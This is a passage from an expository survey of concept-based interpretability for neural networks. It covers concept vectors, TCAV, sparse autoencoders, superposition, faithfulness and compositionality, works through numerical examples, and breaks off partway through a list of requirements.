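# Faithfulness and compositionality of concept-based explanations of neural networks

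## What is a concept-based explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network computes in terms of properties that people have words for, such as "red", "striped" or "past tense". An older method for image classifiers, the heat map, marks the pixels that most influenced a decision but doesn't show what the network detected there. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a classifier labelled "shovel". It explains the label with two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people who clear snow from a driveway tend to wear ski pants. This makes the mistake understandable, but it is much harder to determine whether the network really made it for that reason.

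### Activations and concept vectors

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and then, in most designs, applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. A layer's output for a given input is called its activation (or representation) of that input, and each position in this list of numbers is a neuron. With m neurons, an activation is a point in m-dimensional space. It often helps to split the network in two at some layer and write it as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g turns the input x into the activation a = g(x), and h turns a into the output, usually one score for each class or each possible next word. In a plain chain of layers, x can affect the output only through a, so a is a natural place to look for concepts.

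A concept vector is a direction in this space used to represent one concept. Ideally, activations of red things lie further along the "red" direction than other activations do. A concept score measures how strongly a concept is present in one activation. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, use the cosine similarity, s(a, v) = a·v / (‖a‖ ‖v‖). It is 1 when the activation a and the concept vector v point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose the space has two dimensions, "red" is (1, 0) and "cube" is (0, 1). The activation (3, 1) then scores 0.95 for "red" and 0.32 for "cube". The activation (30, 10) gets the same scores because cosine similarity ignores length. Stein and colleagues also group mutually exclusive concepts into attributes. For example, "red" and "blue" belong to colour,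 and "cube" and "sphere" belong to shape.

### Where the vectors come from

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start from labelled examples. To obtain a vector for "striped", the analyst runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network up to a chosen layer, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points toward the striped side. Their test of whether the concept matters, TCAV, measures how the score for a class, such as "zebra", changes when the activation a moves a very small step along v. This is the directional derivative ∇hₖ(a)·v, where hₖ is the score for class k. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's pictures for which the derivative is positive. Only the sign counts, so a faint influence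 on 80 zebra pictures out of 100 gives the same 0.8 as a strong one. Because random pictures in place of the striped ones would also yield a vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5.

With labelled examples, an analyst can only test concepts that somebody has already thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds concepts without such labels. ACE cuts the pictures of one class into segments at three resolutions, to capture textures, parts of objects and whole objects. It resizes each segment to the full input size, passes it through the network, and groups the resulting activations by k-means clustering, which places k centres so that the points lie close to their nearest centre. It then discards segments that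 fit their cluster poorly. Each remaining cluster counts as a concept, its centre can serve as the concept vector, and TCAV ranks the concepts by importance. Ghorbani and colleagues concede that "concept" is hard to define precisely. They ask instead that a concept's examples be meaningful on their own and resemble one another, and that the concept matter for the prediction.

Clustering assigns each segment to a single concept, which doesn't suit a segment that contains several. Matrix factorisation allows mixtures. It stacks the activations of n inputs as the rows of a matrix A and looks for two smaller matrices, U and V, with A ≈ UVᵀ. The columns of V are the concept vectors, and each row of U holds the strengths of the concepts in one input. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be at right angles to one another and picks the directions along which the activations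 vary most, which minimises the squared error for a given number of vectors. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes drawbacks of PCA. Strengths can be negative, and PCA can miss a concept that is present in every example. If every picture in the set shows a dog's head, the head contributes little to the variation.

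CRAFT uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which requires every entry of U and V to be zero or greater. The activations must also be non-negative, as they are after a ReLU. Concepts can then only add together, not cancel, so they tend to represent parts of things. Fel, Picard and colleagues apply the factorisation to crops of images that the network assigned to a class, correctly or not, because they want to explain the network rather than the labels.

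Apart from the single vectors of Kim and colleagues, which make no claim to add up to anything, all of these methods fit one equation:

a = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₖvₖ + e

The v's are the concept vectors, which together make up the dictionary, and the s's are their strengths in this activation. The weighted sum is the reconstruction of a, and e, the reconstruction error, is the difference between a and that sum. Fel, Boutin and colleagues showed that the methods all minimise the squared size of e but differ in their constraints. K-means, for instance, sets one strength to 1 and the rest to 0. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) starts from the same equation and adds a geometric picture in which the possible reconstructions fill a cone when strengths cannot be negative.

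A concept's strength in this sum can differ from its cosine score. If "orange" has its own vector at 45 degrees to the one for "red", a purely orange activation has strength 0 for "red" but a cosine of 0.71 with it. Anyone who reports that red "is present" should say whether they mean its strength or its cosine score.

### More features than dimensions

One can fit the equation to any collection of vectors, so a good fit does not show that the network stores concepts as directions. The assumption that it does is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) split this hypothesis into two parts. The first is that activations decompose into features that one can understand independently of each other. The second is that each feature has its own direction, so that two features with values x₁ and x₂ appear in the activation as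 x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. A feature in this sense, or "true feature", is a variable that the network itself represents, as opposed to an analyst's estimate of one. It can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the input, because only the last step, from the feature to the activation, has to be linear. For example, whether a picture shows a dog is a highly nonlinear function of the pixels. Elhage and colleagues find the hypothesis plausible partly because the next layer begins with a linear map, so a neuron there can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. This makes linear storage convenient, but it does not rule out exceptions.

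A space of m dimensions can hold only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles can grow exponentially with m. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use this to represent more true features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, features whose directions overlap with its own also become slightly active. The benefit outweighs the interference if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, although Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that rotating perfectly separate directions is enough to produce such neurons.

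Shi and colleagues give an example with two features and a layer with a single neuron. The features could be "the text is in French" (f₁) and "the text mentions a dog" (f₂), each worth 1 when present and 0 when absent. French adds 1 to the activation and a dog subtracts 1, so the activation is f₁ − f₂. To read the features back, we apply ReLU to the activation for French and to its negative for the dog.

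| French | Dog | Activation | Read back as |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | neither |
| yes | no | 1 | French |
| no | yes | −1 | dog |
| yes | yes | 0 | neither |

If each feature occurs independently in 5 per cent of texts, the last row comes up once in 400 texts, and one neuron can represent both features with few errors. If each occurs in half of all texts, the readout fails on one text in four. The ReLU is necessary because the best purely linear readout accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The readout fails when both features are present. A French text about a dog produces exactly the same activation as a text that is neither French nor about a dog, so no later layer or analyst can recover the difference.

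### Sparse autoencoders

PCA cannot list the contents of a layer in superposition, because it has no more vectors than the space has dimensions. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few vectors out of a much larger dictionary. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained on language models, the encoder and the decoder are

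c = ReLU(Ma + b)

â = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

The rows of the matrix M are the dictionary vectors f₁, f₂ and so on. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation a with each of them, adds a constant from b, which can act as a threshold, and sets negative results to zero. The decoder adds up the dictionary vectors with the resulting strengths c, and the sum â is the reconstruction. Training adjusts M and b so as to minimise

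L = ‖a − â‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the strengths times a constant α, and it penalizes each additional vector. Cunningham and colleagues hold each row of M at a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long vectors. For activations of 512 numbers, a dictionary twice as large has 1,024 entries. Users of SAEs call an entry, together with its strength on each input, a feature.

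Other SAEs have separate weights and constants for the encoder and decoder, c = ReLU(W₁a + b₁) and â = W₂c + b₂, similar to the form in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026). The direction that detects a feature can then differ from the direction the decoder adds back.

The penalty favours a reconstruction that is slightly too short, even when the dictionary contains the right vector. In the simplest case, an activation is exactly c times one dictionary vector of length 1. For a strength ĉ, the loss is (c − ĉ)² + αĉ, which is smallest at ĉ = c − α/2 (provided c is larger than α/2).

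The argument for treating the learned vectors as the true features is that if activations are sparse sums of true features, a search for sparse sums has a good chance of finding them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that this condition is an assumption. Anyone who trains an SAE already assumes that features are sparse and linear, even though the training uses no labels. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, note that different random starts can give very different concepts from the same data, so we can't take identifiability (the property that the data and the assumptions allow only one decomposition) for granted either.

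### Plausible, behaviourally faithful, explanatorily faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces its readers, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility. People who could tell at a glance that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. On this view,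 the fact that "ski pants" seems to explain the shovel mistake is not evidence that the network detected ski pants.

Faithfulness has a weaker and a stronger form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. They call it explanatorily faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer.

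Two different programs can decide whether the sum of two whole numbers is even. The first adds the numbers and checks whether the total is divisible by two. The second marks each number as odd or even and answers yes if the marks agree. Both give the same answer for every pair of whole numbers. If a network works like the second program and somebody explains it with the first, the explanation is perfectly faithful to the network's behaviour, but it contains a concept, "the total", that plays no part in the network. For the pairs 7, 5 and 7, 3, the totals are 12 and 10, while the network's intermediate state is "odd, odd" both times. Finding this mismatch requires examining the network's internal states, because the outputs always match.

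Jacovi and Goldberg found that part of the literature assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The same reasoning does lead to the same predictions, but the two programs show that models can make the same predictions while reasoning differently.

Complete explanatory faithfulness would be a poor goal. A full record of the network's computation on an input achieves it trivially, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that such a record is neither concise nor illuminating. Anything shorter leaves something out, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg want to grade faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A list of concepts at one layer is much shorter. At best it describes one intermediate stage correctly, and it can do so without explaining how the network reached that stage or what happens next.

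### From a name to an output

An explanation can fail at any of the several steps between the words "dirt" and "ski pants" and the output "shovel". Clustering, factorisation and SAEs produce unnamed vectors. A person, or now often a language model, looks at the inputs on which a concept is strongest and writes a description. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs for discovery, treats a concept as a natural-language description of this kind, and reserves "interpretable feature" for a feature whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. That standard is demanding, since the crops behind "ski pants" might have supported "padded white cloth" equally well, and the two names lead to different predictions about new pictures. With labelled examples, the name comes first, and the vector may not match it. If the striped things in the analyst's collection are mostly animals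 on grass, the linear classifier may separate them from the random pictures by the grass.

The concept vectors also have to add up to the activation, at least approximately, but even a small error in the sum can greatly change the output. Suppose an activation is (10, 0.1) and the output is 100 times the second number. The reconstruction (10, 0) captures 99.99 per cent of the squared length but changes the output from 10 to 0. Researchers therefore also measure completeness, which is how much of the model's prediction can be recovered from the concept scores alone. Even when the sum is exact, its parts can be wrong. If "red" is (1, 0) and "cube" is (0, 1), the activation (1, 1) could be "red" plus "cube" or a single vector for "red cube", and we can't tell which from the sum alone.

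The network must also use what the activation contains. A later layer may ignore a direction even if a concept shows up clearly along it. Fel, Picard and colleagues count this among the major worries about concept extraction, because the concepts that make sense to people may not be the ones the model uses to classify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Jacqueline Harding, set three conditions for saying that an activation represents a property. First, the activation must carry information about the property. Second, the model must do worse at its task when an intervention, a deliberate change to the activation, removes that information. Third, copying the relevant pattern into the activation of an input that lacks the property must make the model more likely to treat the input as having it. For the astronaut, one would test the last two conditions by removing the "ski pants" component from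 the activation and checking whether the score for "shovel" falls, then adding the component to the activation of a picture without trousers and checking whether the score rises.

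## What does it mean for concepts to compose?

Suppose an explanation attributes the label "shovel" to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants". These concepts may compose in three senses. Their vectors may add, so that the vector for "dirt and ski pants together" is the sum of the vectors for "dirt" and "ski pants". Their effects may add, so that removing both concepts from the activation lowers the "shovel" score by exactly as much as the two separate removals do in total. The explanations may also combine, so that a person who understands each concept alone thereby understands the pair. One of these can hold without the others, so the claim that some concepts "are compositional" is ambiguous unless it specifies the sense.

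*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) starts from a more general principle, usually named after the philosopher Gottlob Frege, that the meanings of the parts and the way they are combined determine the meaning of the whole. Addition is only one of many ways to combine parts, and it ignores how they are arranged. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same parts, so a plain sum would give both sentences the same meaning. Addition dominates work on concept vectors largely because PCA, matrix factorisation and SAEs already reconstruct their inputs as weighted sums.

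*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) adds that the parts must stay intact inside the whole. If "red sphere" had a vector unrelated to those for "red" and "sphere", that vector could still identify red spheres, but nobody could tell from it that red spheres are red.

### When vectors add up

Stein and colleagues call concept vectors compositional if, for two concepts a and b, there are positive weights w₁ and w₂ such that

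R(a and b) = w₁R(a) + w₂R(b)

where R(a) is the concept vector of a. The vector on the left has to come from an independent source, because otherwise the equation is true by decree. Stein and colleagues use averages: the vector for "red sphere" is the mean activation of all pictures of red spheres.

The equation has a convenient consequence for concept scores. For an activation x,

s(x, a and b) = u₁s(x, a) + u₂s(x, b)

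where u₁ is w₁ times the length of R(a), divided by the length of R(a and b), and u₂ is the same for b. This holds because the dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. An analyst who has the scores for "red" and "sphere" can therefore compute the score for "red sphere" without a new vector. The result is not a logical "and", though. With equal factors, an object that scores 0.9 for "red" and 0.1 for "sphere" ties with one that scores 0.5 for both. A logical formula such as "red AND sphere" doesn't allow this kind of compensation.

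For SAEs, compositionality can also be defined using sets of active features instead of sums. The features active on "yellow shovel" should include those active on "shovel" and some of those for "yellow". In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found that SAEs can behave this way on synthetic data but don't do so reliably on language model activations.

The definition applies to concepts from different attributes. "Red" composes with "sphere" but not with "blue", so Stein and colleagues describe each object with exactly one concept per attribute. If no object is both red and blue, there is no independent vector to compare with the sum of the "red" and "blue" vectors. The sum also means something other than "red and blue". Suppose the colours are red, green and blue, all equally common, and each colour's vector is its mean activation minus the mean of all activations.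 The three vectors then sum to zero, so red + blue = −green, which points toward "not green".

### Good concepts with a bad sum

Suppose four objects have two-dimensional activations in which the first number encodes colour and the second encodes shape. If "red" is (1, 0) and "sphere" is (0, −1), their sum is (1, −1). The third column of the table shows the dot product of this sum with each activation. The last column uses the sum of a skewed pair, (1.9, −0.1), where "red" is (1, 0.9) and "sphere" is (0.9, −1).

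| Object | Activation | Score from the clean pair | Score from the skewed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| red sphere | (1, −1) | 2 | 2.0 |
| red cube | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.8 |
| blue sphere | (−1, −1) | 0 | −1.8 |
| blue cube | (−1, 1) | −2 | −2.0 |

Each skewed vector still separates its own concept perfectly. The skewed "red" gives 1.9 and 0.1 to the red objects and −0.1 and −1.9 to the blue ones, and the skewed "sphere" does equally well on shapes. Both vectors would therefore score perfectly on a test of single concepts. But "red" also contains a large component of "cube", and "sphere" contains a large component of "red". When we add the two vectors, the shape components nearly cancel and the colour components reinforce each other, so the sum represents "red" and almost nothing of "sphere".

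The definition is loose enough that the skewed pair satisfies it. The red sphere's vector, (1, −1), equals 0.055 times the skewed "red" plus 1.05 times the skewed "sphere", and both weights are positive. For the red cube, with "cube" as the opposite of "sphere", the two weights are swapped. "Red" therefore contributes almost nothing to the red sphere's vector and almost everything to the red cube's. A useful test should hold the weights fixed, or at least report them.

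Stein and colleagues illustrate a similar case in which vectors for "red" and "blue" combine into "red sphere", although no red sphere is blue. Something similar happens here if "red" is (1, −0.9) and "blue" is (−1, −0.9). Both vectors separate the colours perfectly, but their sum, (0, −1.8), points exactly toward "sphere".

They also offer a theorem that seems to give some protection. If vectors from different attributes have length 1 and are at right angles, and each ranks every object with its concept above every object without it, then their sum should rank every object with the combination above every object without it. The skewed pair meets these conditions once rescaled to length 1 (its dot product is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0), and its sum does rank the red sphere first, but only barely.

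In three dimensions, adding two concept vectors can even rank objects in the wrong order. Let "red" be (1, 0, 0) and "sphere" be (0, −1, 0), and suppose that every blue object has a negative first coordinate. The dot product with the sum of the two vectors is 2 for a red sphere at (1, −1, 10) and 8 for a red cube at (9, 1, 4), because the cube's high red score outweighs its negative sphere score. Cosine similarity gives the same order, since the two activations are almost equally long. Researchers therefore have to test combinations directly, even when the concept vectors are orthogonal and each works perfectly on its own.

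### When effects add up

Even if concepts sum exactly in the activation, their effects on the output may not add. Suppose the strengths of "red" and "sphere" are p and q, each either 0 or 1, and the output is ReLU(p + q − 1). Either concept alone gives 0, but both together give 1. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) prove in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* that effects must add if the rest of the network is affine (a linear map plus a constant) over the activations in question. Real networks are not affine in general, so we have to measure whether effects add.

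### When explanations add up

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, ask for a property they call independent additivity. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the contributions of single features and e(z) is the explanation of z, then

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Their argument rests on the limits of human memory. A dictionary of 25,000 entries, a size they cite for the early language model GPT-2, has about 312 million pairs. If the meaning of each entry depended on which others were active, nobody could learn to read the dictionary. Independent additivity would also help with interventions, since an analyst could change one feature and understand the result without checking all the others.

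The meaning of the plus sign on the right depends on what the explanations are made of. For activations, it means vector addition. For descriptions in words, Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that it usually means stringing the words together, so that "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" give "the big blue bouncy ball". They note that the property follows directly for any linear decoder, but this holds for the vectors and does not carry over to the words. An SAE could add its vectors for "hot" and "dog" without error, and a reader who strings the two labels together would still picture the wrong thing.

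The property allows some structure, such as a "bird" feature that can be active only when the "animal" feature is. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept such trees of features because a person can understand each tree as a unit, without thinking about the others.

### Wiring and meaning

To cover arrangements other than sums, Gauderis and colleagues take a principle from category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things connect. They represent the network as a drawing of boxes joined by wires, where each box is a step of the computation and each wire carries numbers from one step to another. Boxes can stand in sequence or side by side. The drawing is the network's syntax. Its semantics is the function that each box computes, such as multiplication by a matrix of learned weights. The semantics must match the syntax, so if one box follows another in the drawing, the function for the pair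 must be the first box's function followed by the second's.

An analyst can describe a box from its place in the drawing or from what it computes. Gauderis and colleagues require the two descriptions to match. If somebody labels a box "colour detector" because it sits on the branch that leads to the colour output, but the box responds to shape, the descriptions disagree and the label is wrong. Describing behaviour alone isn't enough either, because the two programs for even sums in the previous section would get the same explanation despite their different steps.

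Vague descriptions agree too easily, since "a mathematical function" is correct for every box. Gauderis and colleagues therefore define compositional faithfulness more strictly, requiring that each box's function can be rebuilt from its description to within a tolerance ε. They argue that this condition includes behavioural faithfulness, because rebuilding every part lets one rebuild the whole. This is clearly right when the rebuilding is exact, but the argument needs more care when there is a tolerance, because the next box may multiply a small error by 100.

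One example is a small linear classifier that reads 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. In the first diagram, one box compresses 32 of the inputs to four numbers and sends them to both an animal box and a colour box. The colour box also reads the other 32 inputs directly. Although this diagram shows colour depending on the animal pathway, the learned weights don't mix the two, so cutting the connecting wire doesn't change what the classifier does. The animal and colour branches can then each have their own short explanation. At 8 bits per weight and 16 bits per box or wire, the cut shortens the description from 1,824 bits to 1,744. A single undivided matrix would need 2,096.

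Whether a network's parts compose into something readable depends partly on how the analyst divides the network. Independent additivity corresponds to the simplest wiring, with all the boxes side by side and their outputs added. The framework is a set of conditions, not a method for finding the right boxes. Gauderis and colleagues point out that one can draw any model as connected boxes, and that a shorter drawing may still have parts that people find hard to understand.

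### Hot dogs and Starbucks

Stein and colleagues exclude "hot dog" from their definition because "hot" and "dog" do not combine into its meaning. The phrase breaks Frege's principle as well as the additive rule, because nobody could work out from the two words and their order that it refers to a sausage in a bun. If the vector for "hot dog" is not a sum of those for "hot" and "dog", that is not a flaw in the vectors. The natural remedy is to give the phrase its own entry, as printed dictionaries do.

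Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, think separate entries give up too much. Their example is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can give the company its own vector, which hides any connection with "star" and "coffee". Or it can use the vectors for "star" and "coffee", and then the company looks the same as a star and some coffee that happen to occur together. PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds products of strengths to the decoder. Leaving out the constant and the terms for triples, the reconstruction is

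â = Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ

The product zᵢzⱼ is zero unless both features are active, and the vector bᵢⱼ can point in a direction that no mixture of aᵢ and aⱼ can produce. Choosing each pair's vector independently would take far too many parameters, so Koromilas and colleagues build all the vectors from a small set of shared directions. On GPT-2 Small, this adds about 3 per cent to the size of the SAE.

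This gives the combination a direction of its own, but the product still depends only on the strengths of the two features. If "star" and "coffee" are as strong in an activation from "Starbucks" as in one from "a film star drinking coffee", PolySAE rebuilds the same vector for both. Koromilas and colleagues found that their interaction weights hardly correlate with how often two features occur together (0.06, against 0.82 for the covariance of features in an ordinary SAE), so the products reflect more than frequency. They seem best suited to partly regular combinations, such as the stem and suffix in "administrators", where the same pieces recur in many words.

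A separate SAE entry for a combination of concepts is also weak evidence that the combination's vector is not the sum of its concepts' vectors. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe an SAE that has vectors for two concepts and a third vector, equal to their sum, for inputs with both. The third vector does not improve reconstruction, but it allows one entry to be active instead of two, which a sparsity penalty favours. An SAE may therefore have an entry for "red cube" even if its vector is exactly the sum of the vectors for "red" and "cube".

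### Order and brackets

Stein and colleagues name a second limit of their definition, which concerns the difference between "small (blue car)" and "(small blue) car". The first can be read as a car that is small for a blue car, and the second as a car that is both small and blue. If blue cars tend to be large, a medium-sized one can fit the first description but not the second. A plain sum of the concept vectors gives small + blue + car in both cases. Unequal weights could separate the two vectors, but then a change in bracketing would look the same as a change in the amount of blue.

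*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) begins with the simpler problem of order, which a sum of vectors doesn't record. If a scene's vector is "duck" plus "capybara", a duck on a capybara has the same vector as a capybara on a duck. One remedy is to fix two matrices, A for the animal on top and B for the one below. If x is the duck's vector and y is the capybara's, the duck on the capybara becomes Ax + By. Swapping the animals gives Ay + Bx, which is generally different. If A and B are random rotations, the transformed vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so the sum still shows which animal is in which role.

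Brackets need the same rule applied repeatedly. Let M₁ mark the left part of a phrase and M₂ the right part, and write s, b and c for "small", "blue" and "car":

small (blue car) = M₁s + M₂M₁b + M₂M₂c

(small blue) car = M₁M₁s + M₁M₂b + M₂c

The order of matrix multiplication matters, so "blue" contributes M₂M₁b to one phrase and M₁M₂b to the other. Both lines are still sums, and an SAE could reconstruct them well. But it would list several vectors for "blue", one for each position, with no sign that they belong to one concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. Their argument is a conjecture about idealised networks, and they say it is an open question whether real networks behave this way.

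### Which colour belongs to which shape

A picture of a red cube beside a blue sphere contains the same concepts ("red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere") as a picture of a blue cube beside a red sphere. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, distinguish knowing which features are present in a scene from knowing which objects are. The objects determine the features, but not the reverse. In the coordinates of the table above, the first picture gives (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0) and the second gives (−1, 1) + (1, −1) = (0, 0).

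The addition of the two objects is not what goes wrong. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, distinguish two levels: a scene may be a sum of objects, and each object may be a sum of concepts. Only when both hold does the scene collapse into an unordered bag of concepts. It is enough to change the rule inside each object by adding a product of colour and shape. Here that means a third coordinate, the first number times the second:

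red cube + blue sphere = (1, 1, 1) + (−1, −1, 1) = (0, 0, 2)

blue cube + red sphere = (−1, 1, −1) + (1, −1, −1) = (0, 0, −2)

Under a product rule, the scene is still a sum of its objects, but the pictures now have different representations. Uselis and colleagues trained about 500 small models on synthetic scenes and found that the models that recognised unfamiliar combinations of colour and shape tended to be well described by such a rule. The classical product rule, the outer product, multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. It keeps all the information but turns two vectors of n entries into n² numbers.

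One could instead give every combination its own unrelated vector. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) contrasts these conjunctive codes with compositional codes, in which objects that share a colour also share part of their representation and so interfere with one another. Conjunctive codes avoid this interference, but they need 64 vectors for eight colours and eight shapes, while compositional codes need only 16, and the vector for a red cube no longer helps represent a red sphere.

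Huang and colleagues looked for binding in DINOv2, an image-processing network. Each picture contained 18 objects drawn from 64 combinations of colour and shape. They trained readouts on the single vector that summarises the picture. A linear readout recovered 0.8 per cent of the binding information that goes beyond which features are present, a readout with products of pairs of entries recovered 37.9 per cent, and a deep network recovered 42.4 per cent. An analyst using only dot products would therefore have found the colours and shapes but almost none of the binding. Readouts cannot show whether DINOv2 uses this information. The result may also depend on the number of objects in the picture. In scenes with two objects, Uselis and colleagues could identify the objects 96 per cent of the time using linear readouts of the image vectors of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions.

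Transformers, the design behind DINOv2 and most language models, need not fit all of this into one vector, because they keep a separate activation for each patch of an image or piece of a text. With all the patches available, Huang and colleagues recovered 94.1 per cent of the same information. Wattenberg and Viégas describe one way to link separate activations, which is through a shared identifier. Two activations belong together if a certain matrix maps them to nearly the same vector, as two database records do if they have the same key. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that models which take both images and text use identifiers based on an object's location, regardless of its appearance, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. An identifier of this kind has no meaning on its own and may even be arbitrary for each input. A dictionary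 of concepts could therefore list "red" and "cube" correctly and still leave out the link between them.

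## Do networks represent combinations of concepts as sums?

When we know which concepts each input contains, we don't need to extract concepts from the network to test whether it represents their combinations as sums. We record the activation for each combination, fit one vector per concept so that the sums come as close as possible to those activations, and measure the remaining error. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, generalized this test into a measure called tree reconstruction error.

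### Tree reconstruction error

The analyst chooses a measure of distance between activations and a composition function, which is a rule for combining two vectors into one. Each input needs a known structure, such as "red + cube" or, for a longer phrase, a tree of nested pairs. An optimiser then adjusts one vector per basic concept to bring the composed vectors as close as possible to the real activations. The tree reconstruction error is the average remaining distance, which is zero only if the chosen rule reproduces every activation exactly.

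Suppose we choose addition as the rule and the squared difference as the distance. The table gives the second coordinates of four activations. Changing a cube to a sphere lowers this coordinate by 2 for red objects and by 4 for blue ones, but a sum has to lower it by the same amount for both colors. The total squared difference is smallest when that amount is 3, which we get with 0.5 for "red", −0.5 for "blue", 1 for "cube" and −2 for "sphere".

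| Object | Activation | Best sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| red sphere | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| blue cube | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| blue sphere | −3 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

Each sum is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. The four numbers have a variance of 2.75, so the sums account for 1 − 0.25/2.75, or 91 per cent, of the variance. The fitted values are not unique, because adding 1 to both colour values and subtracting 1 from both shape values gives the same four sums. The measure can therefore show that sums fit the numbers well, but not how much "red" contributes on its own.

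It is better to report the error relative to the variation in activations, because a network that gives every input the same activation has an error of zero. When Andreas trained a small image classifier, the error started low, while the activations barely distinguished the inputs, then rose and later fell again.

The choice of composition function matters even more. Andreas proves that if every input has its own structure, some composition function always brings the error to zero. It can be a lookup table that returns 1 for "red" and "cube", −1 for "red" and "sphere", and so on. For the table above, even adding a product of colour and shape to the sum gives us enough adjustable numbers to match any four values exactly. With eight colours and eight shapes, the same kind of rule would have to fit 64 activations, so a good fit would be informative. The analyst therefore has to commit to a restricted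 rule before looking at the result.

### Phrases and their parts

*Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (Liu and Neubig, 2022) applied this approach to 823,000 English phrases and four early language models (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2). The rules tested ranged from a plain sum to a small neural network. In most cases the best rule was a weighted sum plus a constant vector, with the same weights for all phrases. For BERT, the vector for "green eggs and ham" was about 12 times the vector for "green eggs" plus 20 times the vector for "and ham", plus the constant.

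The predicted vectors had high cosine similarity to the real ones, but even unrelated phrases have similar vectors in these models, because the activations lie in a narrow cone. Liu and Neubig therefore also compared each prediction with the vector of a random phrase, and the weighted sum with a constant still did best in most cases.

However, how well a sum fit a phrase's vector was at most weakly related to whether the phrase's meaning comes from its parts. Liu and Neubig matched idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, and three people rated how much of each phrase's meaning comes from its parts. A sum should fit "population growth" better than "gravy train", but the rank correlation between the ratings and the fit ranged from only −0.05 to 0.19, depending on the model and on how they extracted the vector. RoBERTa's vector for "noble gas" was closer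 to its vector for "noble" than to its vector for "gas", even though a noble gas is a type of gas.

So a phrase's vector can be close to a sum of vectors for its parts even if the phrase's meaning doesn't come from the meanings of those parts. Either these models hardly represented idiomatic meanings in the vectors that Liu and Neubig examined, or they did so in a component too small to affect the cosine. All four models are very small by current standards, and larger ones may treat idioms differently.

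### Why new combinations might require sums

Training data may contain many pictures of cats on people and very few of people on cats, but we want a network to recognise both. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what the network's activations must look like if it succeeds. They consider k attributes with n concepts each, which gives nᵏ combinations. They keep the network fixed and train a linear readout for each attribute on only some of the combinations. Each readout scores every concept of its attribute and predicts the one with the highest score.

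Uselis and colleagues impose three requirements:

- **Divisibility:** for every combination, some region of activation space must exist that the readouts assign to it.
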